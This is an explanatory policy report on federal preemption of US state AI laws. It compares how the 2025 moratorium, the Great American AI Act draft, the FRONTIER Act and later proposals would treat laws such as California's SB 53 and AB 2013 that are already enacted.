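# Should Federal AI Preemption Void State Laws Already Enacted, or Only Future Ones?

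## What is federal preemption, and how many state AI laws could it reach?

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land," so a valid act of Congress overrides state statutes that conflict with it or that it expressly displaces. Congress has preempted state rules on telecommunications and internet taxes, but it has passed no comparable act for artificial intelligence (AI). States have passed their own AI laws, mostly since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to stop or limit them. The Senate rejected the first attempt 99 to 1 in July 2025, and by early December 2026 none of the later proposals had become law.

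Any proposal for Congress to preempt state AI laws has to settle whether to void the laws states have already passed or block only new ones. The effect of that choice depends on how many laws there are and what they require. Published counts for 2025 alone range from 20 to 159.

### How a federal act can treat an existing law

Congress has four options for a state law already on the books. It can void the law, normally putting a federal standard in its place. It can suspend the law for a fixed number of years through a moratorium. It can spare the law because of its date. Or it can spare the law because of its type, through a savings clause, which lists the kinds of state law, such as criminal statutes, that stay in force whatever their age. Suspending a state law can leave nothing in its place, because a moratorium need not come with a federal standard, as Alvarez (2025) points out in *Moratoriums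 and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*.

Whether a proposal reaches existing state laws depends more on what it bars states from doing than on what it is called. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, argued for preemption and offered as a fallback a "learning period moratorium" on new AI rules, under which states could keep enforcing the laws they already had. The moratorium that appeared in the House within a week would have barred states from enforcing AI laws, both existing and new. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* classes it as express preemption for that reason.

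HB 3773, an Illinois law from August 2024, forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against protected classes. A federal ban on "adopting" AI laws would not affect it, because Illinois had already adopted it. A ban on "enforcing" them would leave it on the books but prevent the state from enforcing it. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, rated it "likely" to be voided by the 2025 text. A 2026 House discussion draft covers both adoption and enforcement, barring states from "establishing, continuing in effect, or enforcing" laws on AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

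A federal preemption statute can spare older state laws in two ways. A prospective-only rule preempts only laws enacted after a stated date. A grandfather clause exempts laws that existed on the stated date from a prohibition that otherwise covers every state AI law. Both spare the same laws at first, but they differ when a state amends an old one. A prospective-only rule would presumably preempt the amendment but not the original text. Under a grandfather clause, the state would have to show that the amended statute is still the law that the exemption protects. Drafters also have to say whether "existing" means enacted or in effect, since states often pass AI laws a year or more before they take effect.

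### The laws most often named

The six laws below come up often in this debate. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) lists five of them in its *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), which it deliberately limits to laws that govern private companies across sectors.

California has three such laws. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to send California summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information about their training data. SB 942 requires companies to provide a way to detect AI-generated content. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) gave 2026 as the year these requirements start. According to the compliance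 website AI Law Tracker, SB 942 was the last to take effect, on August 2.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 are similar to California's SB 53 but stricter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, both give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with 15 days and $1 million in California. New York enacted its law at the end of 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois law also requires yearly third-party audits. In early July, Brennen (2026) reported in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that the Illinois bill had passed the legislature but was not yet law. By August 3, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed it as enacted.

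Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, was the broadest of the six. It required developers and deployers (businesses that use AI systems) to take care to guard against algorithmic discrimination, and it required impact assessments for high-risk uses. The legislature first delayed the act's start from February to June 30, 2026 (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025, *The State of State AI*). In its 2026 session, it replaced the act with the Colorado ADMT (automated decision-making technology) Act, which covers more kinds of technology but requires less governance. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), transparency and consumer rights replaced many of the old requirements, though a new liability regime encourages companies to adopt similar internal safeguards. AI Law Tracker still lists Colorado's law under its old number, with a start date of January 1, 2027.

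So the duties in Colorado's 2024 act never bound anyone, although the White House had singled out the act as an example of what was wrong with state regulation. Colorado also shows how much a cutoff date can matter. If Congress had blocked new state AI laws in 2025 and spared the old ones without allowing amendments, Colorado could have repealed its act but might not have been able to pass the lighter one.

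### What the trackers count

Counts of state AI laws differ, largely because people define an AI law differently. MultiState, a government-relations firm, uses about the widest definition. Its tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, covers task forces, budget items, regulatory sandboxes, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and generative AI, and its totals also include deepfake laws and rules on government use of AI.

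The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves legislators and their staffs, tracks AI-related bills almost as broadly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025), 12.5 percent of the bills NCSL tracked in 2025 concerned government use, 6.0 percent studies and 4.5 percent elections, while 10.5 percent fell under private-sector use.

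The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, wanted to know what companies would have to comply with, so Gluck and colleagues left out bills and resolutions that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal statutes (including many deepfake laws), and bills on elections, housing, workforce development and public education. They kept rules for government agencies if those rules would bind private vendors. They say they also excluded bills on task forces, but their chart puts 7.5 percent of the bills in that category. The Transparency Coalition (2025), which tracks AI legislation, and the think tank Brookings published smaller tallies than NCSL's as the year went on.

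| Who counted | Period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | All of 2025 | 1,208 | 145 | Anything AI-related, including study bodies, government use and deepfakes |
| NCSL, in the Future of Privacy Forum breakdown | 2025 | 1,033 | About 100 | AI-related bills, including studies and government use |
| Transparency Coalition | To late October 2025 | Nearly 600 | 73 | AI-related bills |
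| Brookings | To June 27, 2025 | 260 | 22 | AI measures, including government use |
| Gluck and colleagues | To early fall 2025 | 210 | 20 | Bills likely to affect private companies |

NCSL's figure of about 100 laws comes from one of its officials, quoted by PYMNTS. The 20 in the bottom row needs correcting because Gluck and colleagues counted any bill that had cleared both chambers, and nine of the 20 were still waiting for a governor to act. California Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed three bills that they list as enacted, SB 7, SB 11 and AB 1064. The NYU Center on Technology Policy has the highest total for the year. Its director, Brennen, counts 159 AI laws in 46 states and lists another 37 on data centers separately.

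The gap between trackers grew in 2026. In March, MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) listed 1,561 bills in 45 states, while the Free State Foundation (2026), using NCSL's tracker, reported just over 800 in 44 states and the District of Columbia. Comparing years is harder still because 23 states allow bills to carry over from 2025 to 2026, so the same bill can be counted in both years. The number of enacted laws is steadier. Brennen counts 109 laws from 29 states by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 from 39 states by the same date in 2025.

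### Where "1,000 state AI bills" came from

On May 9, 2025, Frazier and Thierer argued for preemption, citing 1,000 AI bills that legislators had introduced in a little over four months. They noted that the vast majority were state bills, though some were federal. Five days later NCSL (2025), which opposed the House moratorium, put the number of state bills at about 550. Both counts may be right, because definitions of an AI bill differ widely.

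Frazier and Thierer had written of "AI-related bills," but the wording changed as others repeated the figure. By July, Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) referred to "more than 1,000 AI regulatory bills," and the venture capital firm a16z wrote that states had "proposed more than 1,000 AI laws." Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) reports that in 2026 David Sacks, the White House AI czar, was citing 1,200 bills as a sign of fifty states heading in fifty directions.

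Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read state AI bills and reviewed outside analyses for *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"* (2025). Adler estimated that roughly 40 percent of the bills were not really about AI, that roughly 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers, and that about 80 percent of state bills never become law. Adler would be surprised if more than about 40 proposed bills a year mattered for frontier AI development. Dean Ball, then an official in Trump's Office of Science and Technology Policy, likewise thought only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

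Broader classifications of bills show a similar pattern. The ACLU (2026) used topic modeling on 1,804 state and federal bills and found that creating task forces was one of the popular themes. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* lists 223 bills in its largest group, public-sector governance, and 113 in consumer protection.

None of this refutes the original complaint, because Adler's 90 percent covers only duties on developers, and many bills instead regulate the hospitals, insurers and employers that use AI. The NCSL official in PYMNTS said that about 450 of the year's roughly 1,000 bills aimed at the private sector. The IAPP, also working from NCSL data, puts the number at 589 for 2025, clearly up from 86 in 2023. Frazier and Thierer claimed that most state AI bills seek to regulate in some fashion, but these figures put the share at close to half.

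### From 1,208 bills to the laws that bind developers

MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* tracks 1,208 AI bills through the end of the 2025 state sessions. States enacted 144 of them, or 12 percent (the firm's tracker now lists 145). Of those 144 laws, 67 deal with deepfakes, 22 put mandates only on public bodies, and 27 contain no mandate, like the Mississippi law on an AI study task force. The remaining 28, a little over 2 percent of the bills introduced, put specific mandates on private developers or deployers.

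Most of the 28 laws do not regulate how AI models are built. In November, when the total stood at 26, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) classified 16 of them as laws on deployers. Nebraska, for example, forbids health insurance reviewers to deny care based solely on an algorithm, and California requires food delivery platforms to let customers reach a human being. The other ten were classified as laws on developers, though some are narrow. Oregon's only bars nonhumans from using nursing titles. New York's RAISE Act, enacted in December, brought the number of developer laws to eleven. Adler's percentages were one reader's round numbers, produced during a political fight, but applied to 1,000 bills they imply about twelve such laws, which is close to the actual count. Only two of the eleven, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, are frontier safety laws.

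MultiState's method slightly overcounts bills and undercounts laws that bind companies. New York legislators often file the same bill in both chambers, and the firm counts the pair as two bills introduced but one law enacted, which makes the share of bills that become law look smaller than it is. The firm also lists each law under only one category. It lists a Texas law that gives websites 72 hours to take down sexual deepfakes under deepfakes, although the law plainly binds companies. The true number of laws with private-sector mandates is therefore somewhat above 28.

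A federal act that voided existing laws would reach back more than one year. Hayden analyzed 276 AI-related laws, including state budgets, that states enacted from 2023 through 2025, and found that 33 of them, in 12 states, contained rules specific to developers or deployers. That count looks low given that MultiState's November list has 26 laws from 13 states for 2025 alone, so Hayden must have used a narrower definition. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) listed more than 200 state AI laws in May 2026. Adding Brennen's 109 for the first half of 2026 to Hayden's 276 would put the broad total near 400, if the two definitions match. Probably several dozen of those laws impose requirements on private companies.

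The number of pending state AI bills bears on whether Congress should block new laws, because it suggests what states may do next. But it is a poor predictor. MultiState had counted more bills by March 2026 than in all of 2025, yet by Brennen's count states had enacted fewer laws by July than they had a year earlier. Pending bills are not evidence for voiding existing laws, since a bill that dies in committee imposes no compliance costs. The case for voiding has to rest on what enacted laws make companies do.

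A short list of binding laws does not defeat that case, because one California statute can bind most of the leading developers. Frazier and Thierer argued in 2025 that if even a handful of states had their own versions of the RAISE Act, AI labs would have to look for different auditors in different states. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), written from the standpoint of startups, also blames inconsistency rather than any single rule. Three states now have frontier safety laws, which differ on deadlines, penalties and audits. Some differences look easy to manage, since a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Others, like the Illinois audit, add real work, and counting bills or laws does not measure how much.

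## What would each federal proposal do to laws already on the books?

The preemption proposals in Congress have narrowed since 2025. The first covered nearly all AI regulation, a June 2026 draft covered rules on developing AI models, and a July 2026 bill covers three kinds of rules on catastrophic risk. None of the three exempts state laws enacted before a certain date. The first two clearly apply to laws already enacted. The July bill's effect on those laws depends on what the word "new" means.

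### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill under which, for ten years, no state "may enforce" laws regulating AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the clause covered laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with an exception for laws viewed as "facilitating" AI. Because the ban applied to enforcement, it would have suspended existing laws such as AB 2013 until 2035. The bill included no federal AI standard to replace them.

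The Senate version tied the ban to money from BEAD, a federal broadband grant program. A state would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws only if it took the money. In a letter that November, the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) called such proposals "deeply misguided" and argued they would punish communities for insisting on safeguards and delay unrelated broadband projects.

Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then worked out a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted some subjects, including children's online safety and the use of a person's name or likeness, provided the state law did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A state law protecting minors from companion chatbots might have survived, but SB 53 would not have. Blackburn soon withdrew from the deal, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the whole provision. Since senators voted on the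 provision as a package, the result does not show how many objected to suspending existing laws in particular.

Sen. Marsha Blackburn later wrote a broader AI bill. According to her office's summary, it would preempt state laws related to how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and would require those developers to publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 fit the summary's description of the laws to be preempted, and the summary mentions no exception for laws already in force.

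### The December 2025 order and the March 2026 framework

After the Senate vote, the White House tried other approaches. In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On December 11, he signed an executive order on a national AI policy framework.

The order cannot void a state law, because the Supremacy Clause does not cover a president's order. It can direct federal agencies to use the powers they already have, and it set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. If the task force sues, a state can generally keep enforcing its law unless a judge finds that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) also describes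 direct political pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. That pressure can stop a bill from passing, but it removes an enacted law only if the state legislature agrees to repeal it.

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens, and in particular that it stop states from regulating AI development or penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. States would keep generally applicable laws, such as those on fraud and child protection, along with zoning power over data centers and control over their own use of AI. Because these categories sort state laws by subject, a 2025 law on model development would be treated the same as a 2027 one.

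### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft is 269 pages long. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft's preemption clause, Section 121, applies to any state law "specifically regulating the development of any AI model." States could not keep such laws in effect, so the draft clearly covers existing ones.

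Rep. Lori Trahan's office described the effect on those laws in gentler terms. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize," and separately lists AB 2013 and part of SB 942 as laws it would "preempt." Section 121 is also titled "Federalization of State Laws Regulating AI Model Development," according to the office's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

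The preemption clause in the draft Great American AI Act contains a single prohibition, which applies to any state law that specifically regulates model development. If SB 53 is such a law, California could no longer enforce it, just as it could no longer enforce AB 2013. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the three frontier laws among those the clause could preempt. "Federalize" refers to other sections of the draft, which would impose similar duties nationwide and let state attorneys general help enforce them.

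The replacement would give developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, as California does, so New York and Illinois would lose their 72-hour deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum also found no federal counterpart to the ownership and business information filings that those two states require. The federal version could be stronger in other respects. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) points out that the Commerce Department could set minimum quality standards for safety frameworks, whereas a company can satisfy SB 53 with a document that covers each required item but reveals little.

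The draft would offer much less in place of AB 2013, California's training-data rule. AB 2013 applies to developers of any size, while the draft's mandatory duties fall mainly on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Trahan's office presents this as a benefit because startups and open-source developers would no longer have to comply. The draft would also replace SB 942's mandatory watermarks with voluntary standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

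The rest of the draft's reach depends on the word "development." The draft defines it as a developer's acts before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and it preserves state rules on what happens afterwards. California could therefore argue that even SB 53's incident-reporting duty survives, because a company that reports an incident involving a released model is not developing anything in the ordinary sense.

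Commentators disagree more openly about laws on companion bots. DLA Piper expects these laws to remain unaffected. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, is less sure, because a company might be able to comply with some of them, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, only by changing how it trains its model. Bullock also thinks the clause would "almost certainly" preempt Colorado's ADMT Act and Texas's TRAIGA, which among other things prohibits developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

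Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating." The phrase is narrower than "relating to," but Bullock expects courts to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which the state had no power to do. A court could treat a chatbot law the same way if it in effect required retraining a model. The Future of Privacy Forum also considers the boundary of preemption uncertain, but it thinks the draft's exception for post-deployment rules would probably protect a law about how companies offer chatbots to the public.

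Section 121 would expire three years after enactment. DLA Piper notes that the federal transparency and audit sections would expire on the same schedule. A preempted statute normally stays in the state code, so California could presumably resume enforcing SB 53 then, unless it had repealed the law. In effect, the draft would suspend the frontier laws for three years and temporarily replace them with federal requirements.

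The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, and the sponsors never introduced it in that form. Seven weeks later they turned part of it into a separate bill.

### The FRONTIER Act and the word "new"

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with Trahan and four other members. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides that no state may "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

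- disclosure of information about catastrophic risk
- third-party audits and verification related to catastrophic risk
- reports to government about safety incidents

The bill is much narrower than the June draft. California could very likely keep AB 2013, because that law is about training data in general and Section 9 covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk. SB 942 also falls outside the three areas. The bill separately protects state laws on harm to minors from AI systems, which removes most of the doubt about companion-chatbot laws written for children. To keep chatbot laws that protect adults, a state would have to rely on the exception for rules about use and deployment, or on the fact that such laws seldom deal with catastrophic risk.

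SB 53 clearly falls within the three areas, where the federal bill is ambiguous. The bill does not define "new," and Section 9 has no cutoff or expiry date.

**"New" as later in time.** On this reading, an obligation is new if a state creates it after the federal act becomes law. California could keep enforcing SB 53 as it stands, and New York and Illinois could keep their laws, but no state could add duties in the three areas. Section 9 would then be prospective-only preemption, with the usual uncertainty about later amendments and about laws enacted but not yet in effect, such as the RAISE Act.

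If **"new" means additional to federal duties**, a state obligation is new whenever federal law does not already impose it, whatever its date. SB 53 would lose the parts that go beyond the federal bill. Its requirement to publish a safety framework might survive, because the bill contains a very similar one. Its requirement to send California summaries of internal risk assessments probably would not, because the bill has developers report such risks to a federal official instead. What remained of SB 53 in the three areas would add little to federal law except a second set of penalties. Its whistleblower protections should survive on either reading, because they are not disclosure, audit or incident-reporting rules.

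The ordinary meaning of "new" favors the later-in-time reading, since people usually call a law new because it is recent. The bill's history also offers some support. The June draft barred states from "continuing in effect" laws on model development, and the July bill dropped that phrase. The sponsors could have kept it if they had wanted to displace SB 53.

The text also contains evidence that Section 9 covers laws already enacted. Sparing older laws normally requires a date, and Section 9 has none. The drafters did include such a limit in Section 3, which lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds that decide which developers the act covers. A paragraph there headed "Prospective application" limits each change to obligations arising on or after its effective date. The verb "enforce" doesn't show which reading is correct, because a ban on enforcing new obligations makes sense under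 both.

The sponsors' explanation is the best evidence of what they intended. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes Section 9 as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples. That description is hard to reconcile with a clause that leaves all three in force. The sponsors could have meant only that they wanted to prevent similar laws in future, but this would be a strange way to say so.

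*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, likewise promises a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, and Trahan refers in it to a "single, clear national standard." Keeping three different state laws in force alongside the federal act would not produce a single standard.

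At least one outside group also seems to have assumed that the bill would preempt state laws already enacted. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* (2026) collects reactions to the bill, most of them favorable. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) praised the bill but asked the sponsors to make sure that state laws "are not preempted until their federal replacements are ready." The request would make little sense if the bill did not affect laws already in force.

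AVERI's concern matters because of the bill's timetable. Large frontier developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their federal safety frameworks, but Section 9 has no delayed start. Under the additional-duties reading, California might have to stop enforcing some duties before any federal duty replaced them. It is also unclear how a court would compare state and federal duties during that year, since the federal ones would be law but not yet due.

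The sponsors probably meant to displace the parts of the three frontier laws that go beyond the federal act. But a court would begin with the statute's text and give limited weight to a summary from a sponsor's office, so California would have a serious argument that SB 53 survives intact. Congress could settle the question by adding either "whenever enacted" or "enacted after the date of this Act."

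### Proposals from fall 2026

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are leading talks on a separate Senate bill, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of some models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was not known whether the override would include laws already in force.

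Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. The draft would also override some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, so the leaked version does not reliably show what the company wants for existing statutes.

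On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which takes another approach. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs calling the act "a floor – not a ceiling" that lets states adopt stronger protections. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it would leave room for states to set their own safeguards.

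A federal floor would let states enforce stricter laws regardless of when they were enacted. If the federal act gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour rule and another state could pass a 48-hour rule later. A weaker state law could stay on the books, but developers would still have to meet the stricter federal requirement. Deadlines are easy to compare, but different kinds of rules are harder. For instance, a state audit requirement and a federal licensing system for auditors may each be stricter in some respects. The final text would have to specify who decides which rule is stronger.

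Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on the same day, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The July wording of Section 9 may therefore change. Any bill that Congress has not passed before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The proposals applied to three state laws

The table shows what the main proposals would do to SB 53, AB 2013 and a typical law requiring companion chatbots to protect minors. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have not yet published the bill, so its entries are based on their description.

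| Proposal | SB 53 (frontier safety) | AB 2013 (training data) | Companion-chatbot law for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | No enforcement for ten years | No enforcement for ten years | No enforcement for ten years |
| Blackburn-Cruz compromise, 2025 | No enforcement for five years | No enforcement for five years | Might survive as a child safety law |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Probably loses force for three years; similar federal duties apply | Loses force for three years; no close federal equivalent | Probably survives; at risk if compliance requires retraining a model |
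| FRONTIER Act, "new" as later in time | Stays in force, but California may be unable to strengthen it | Stays in force | Stays in force |
| FRONTIER Act, "new" as additional | Loses disclosure and reporting duties that go beyond federal law | Stays in force | Stays in force |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Stays in force; matters where stronger than federal law | Probably stays in force | Probably stays in force |

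## Would exempting generally applicable law protect existing statutes?

Most of the federal proposals would spare "generally applicable" state laws, roughly those that do not single out AI. Because the exemption is a savings clause with no cutoff date, a state could keep applying a decades-old consumer protection act to chatbots and pass a similar one next year.

An exemption for generally applicable law matters more when the federal ban is broad. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services." Bullock (2025) points out in *AI Federalism* that the act left in place state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licenses. Even so, the Supreme Court has held that the act can displace general state laws that affect airline prices or services only indirectly. An explicit exemption guards against that result. It was especially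 important for the 2025 House moratorium because the moratorium covered nearly every law that regulates AI.

### How the wordings differ

The House text spared a requirement in a generally applicable law only if the state imposed it "in the same manner" on non-AI systems with "comparable functions," according to Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025). A ban on deceptive advertising would pass this test because it covers advertisements however a company produces them. IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* concluded that the clause, with its "double-negative nested exceptions," seemed designed to leave technology-neutral laws alone.

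The Blackburn-Cruz compromise listed child online safety laws and its other exemptions as examples of generally applicable laws, but protected them only if they passed its "undue or disproportionate burden" test. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued that a comma before the burden test made it apply to the whole list, including the laws Blackburn most wanted to protect. A law that treated all companies alike could therefore have failed the test by burdening AI companies more than others. Arnold and Bullock thought some data protection and facial recognition laws might lose their protection for that reason.

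Sen. Maria Cantwell objected that states, school districts and parents would have to prove a law was not an undue burden, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. When Blackburn dropped the deal, she called its language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most," Axios (2025) reported. In *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, the R Street Institute dismissed the worry about the burden test and predicted instead that states would stretch the exemption to regulate AI under another name.

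The sponsor's summary of the Great American AI Act draft includes no such test. The draft exempts laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI from preemption. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan counts civil rights, labor, copyright, and consumer privacy laws as laws of general applicability, and product liability claims as common-law remedies.

Section 9(c) of the FRONTIER Act protects generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers." The bill defines a developer as any entity that builds, trains or owns a model, even for internal use, but not a company that only deploys one. A separate paragraph lets states regulate deployers and users, as long as they impose no substantive obligations on developers regarding "model development, training, evaluation, or release," according to the U.S. House of Representatives text.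 Most general laws would be safe even without Section 9(c), because the bill bans only three kinds of rules on catastrophic risk.

### What courts might make of the phrase

Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* for the Institute for Law & AI, found that experts agree on little about what “generally applicable” means, except that such a law does not single out AI. SB 53 would probably fail even that minimal test, because it puts new duties specifically on AI companies.

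Other laws are harder to classify. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 bans copying an artist's voice without permission, whatever the technology, but legislators plainly passed it because AI had made such copying easy. An older law written without AI in mind might still burden AI more than other technologies. Bullock expects courts to disagree about both kinds of law. The institute found some preemption cases that discuss "generally applicable," but none that help much with AI.

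The phrase "generally applicable" may come from constitutional law. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* compares it to cases on religious freedom, where a neutral, generally applicable law can survive even if it burdens religious practice, while a law that targets religion faces strict scrutiny. If courts borrowed that approach, an old privacy law that burdened AI companies heavily without targeting them would remain exempt from preemption, but it might lose that exemption under the Blackburn-Cruz burden test.

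Decisions on other preemption statutes suggest that neutral wording won't always save a law. In the analysis of the Great American AI Act draft described earlier, Bullock contrasts two approaches. The CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law on commercial email, preempts state laws that "expressly" regulate its subject, so courts look at the state law's text. Under broader clauses in federal laws on meat inspection, clean air, energy efficiency and trucking, courts have considered the state law's effect. In the slaughterhouse case, *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court worried that otherwise "any State could impose any regulation on slaughterhouses" by writing it as a sales ban.

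Those clauses were broader than the draft's, as Bullock acknowledges, and the cases concerned the reach of a federal ban, so they are only an indirect guide to how courts would read an exemption. If courts did look at a state law's effect to decide whether it is exempt, a company could argue that the ELVIS Act is in effect an AI law. Tennessee could answer with the presumption against preemption, under which courts read ambiguous federal laws in favor of traditional state powers. Courts disagree about whether the presumption applies when Congress has expressly preempted state law.

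### Four kinds of state law

An old civil rights or consumer protection act would be safe under nearly every wording. In a 2024 advisory, the Massachusetts attorney general said that the state's existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws apply to AI as they would in any other context. None of the four proposals would clearly stop a state from enforcing such laws. The only real risk is the Blackburn-Cruz burden test, which would have given companies grounds to sue.

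Privacy and social media laws were much less secure in 2025. Texas lets residents opt out of some profiling done by "solely automated processing," and New York restricts addictive feeds for minors. Haykel rated it "possible" that the moratorium would preempt each law. The moratorium covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI, and it defined them to include systems that produce scores or recommendations through statistical modeling or data analytics. A company could therefore have argued that the equal-treatment test was impossible to pass, because hardly any comparable system fell outside the definition.

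In their R Street Institute guide to the moratorium, Frazier and Thierer expected broad privacy laws to stay in force and only AI-specific additions to be at risk. They suggested that a state worried about biased lending could write rules for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending" instead of for AI alone. But the moratorium also covered automated decision systems, so such a law might still have been preempted.

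The 2026 proposals threaten these laws less. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the most likely exception is a set of California privacy regulations on using personal data to train automated decision tools. Bullock's analysis and a newsletter reply to it, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, both include some of these regulations among the rules the draft could preempt.

It is unclear whether a court should judge an AI-specific amendment to a general statute by its underlying principle or by its text. HB 3773 is part of the Illinois Human Rights Act and applies a general ban on discrimination, but its text is about AI. Just Security describes the same problem with laws requiring bias audits of hiring tools, which look general if judged by their anti-discrimination principle and AI-specific if judged by their text. The House wording favored the narrower, text-based view because it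 applied its test to each requirement. HB 3773 requires employers to tell employees when they use AI, and no matching duty covers other tools.

If federal law preempted HB 3773, Illinois could still enforce the rest of its Human Rights Act against an employer whose software rejected applicants because of race. The state would lose the notice requirement and the explicit rule against using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class.

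The ELVIS Act had a better chance of surviving under the House text, since Tennessee could argue that it only closed a loophole in an existing publicity statute. Haykel thought the result would depend on whether a court looked at the 2024 amendment alone or the whole statute. Arnold and Bullock expected the act to fail the burden test because AI companies would bear almost all of its costs. The Great American AI Act draft would probably spare both HB 3773 and the ELVIS Act because they are laws about the use of AI. Neither law concerns the catastrophic risks covered by the FRONTIER Act.

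No version of the exemption would protect laws written only for AI developers, such as SB 53 and AB 2013. Whether they survive depends entirely on the scope of each federal ban.

| State law | House moratorium | Blackburn-Cruz compromise | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old civil rights or consumer protection act | Safe | Probably safe, with some lawsuits | Safe | Safe |
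| Privacy or social media law that reaches algorithms | Courts would have to decide | Courts would have to decide | Mostly safe; some rules on training could fall | Safe |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Probably falls | Probably falls | Probably safe | Safe |
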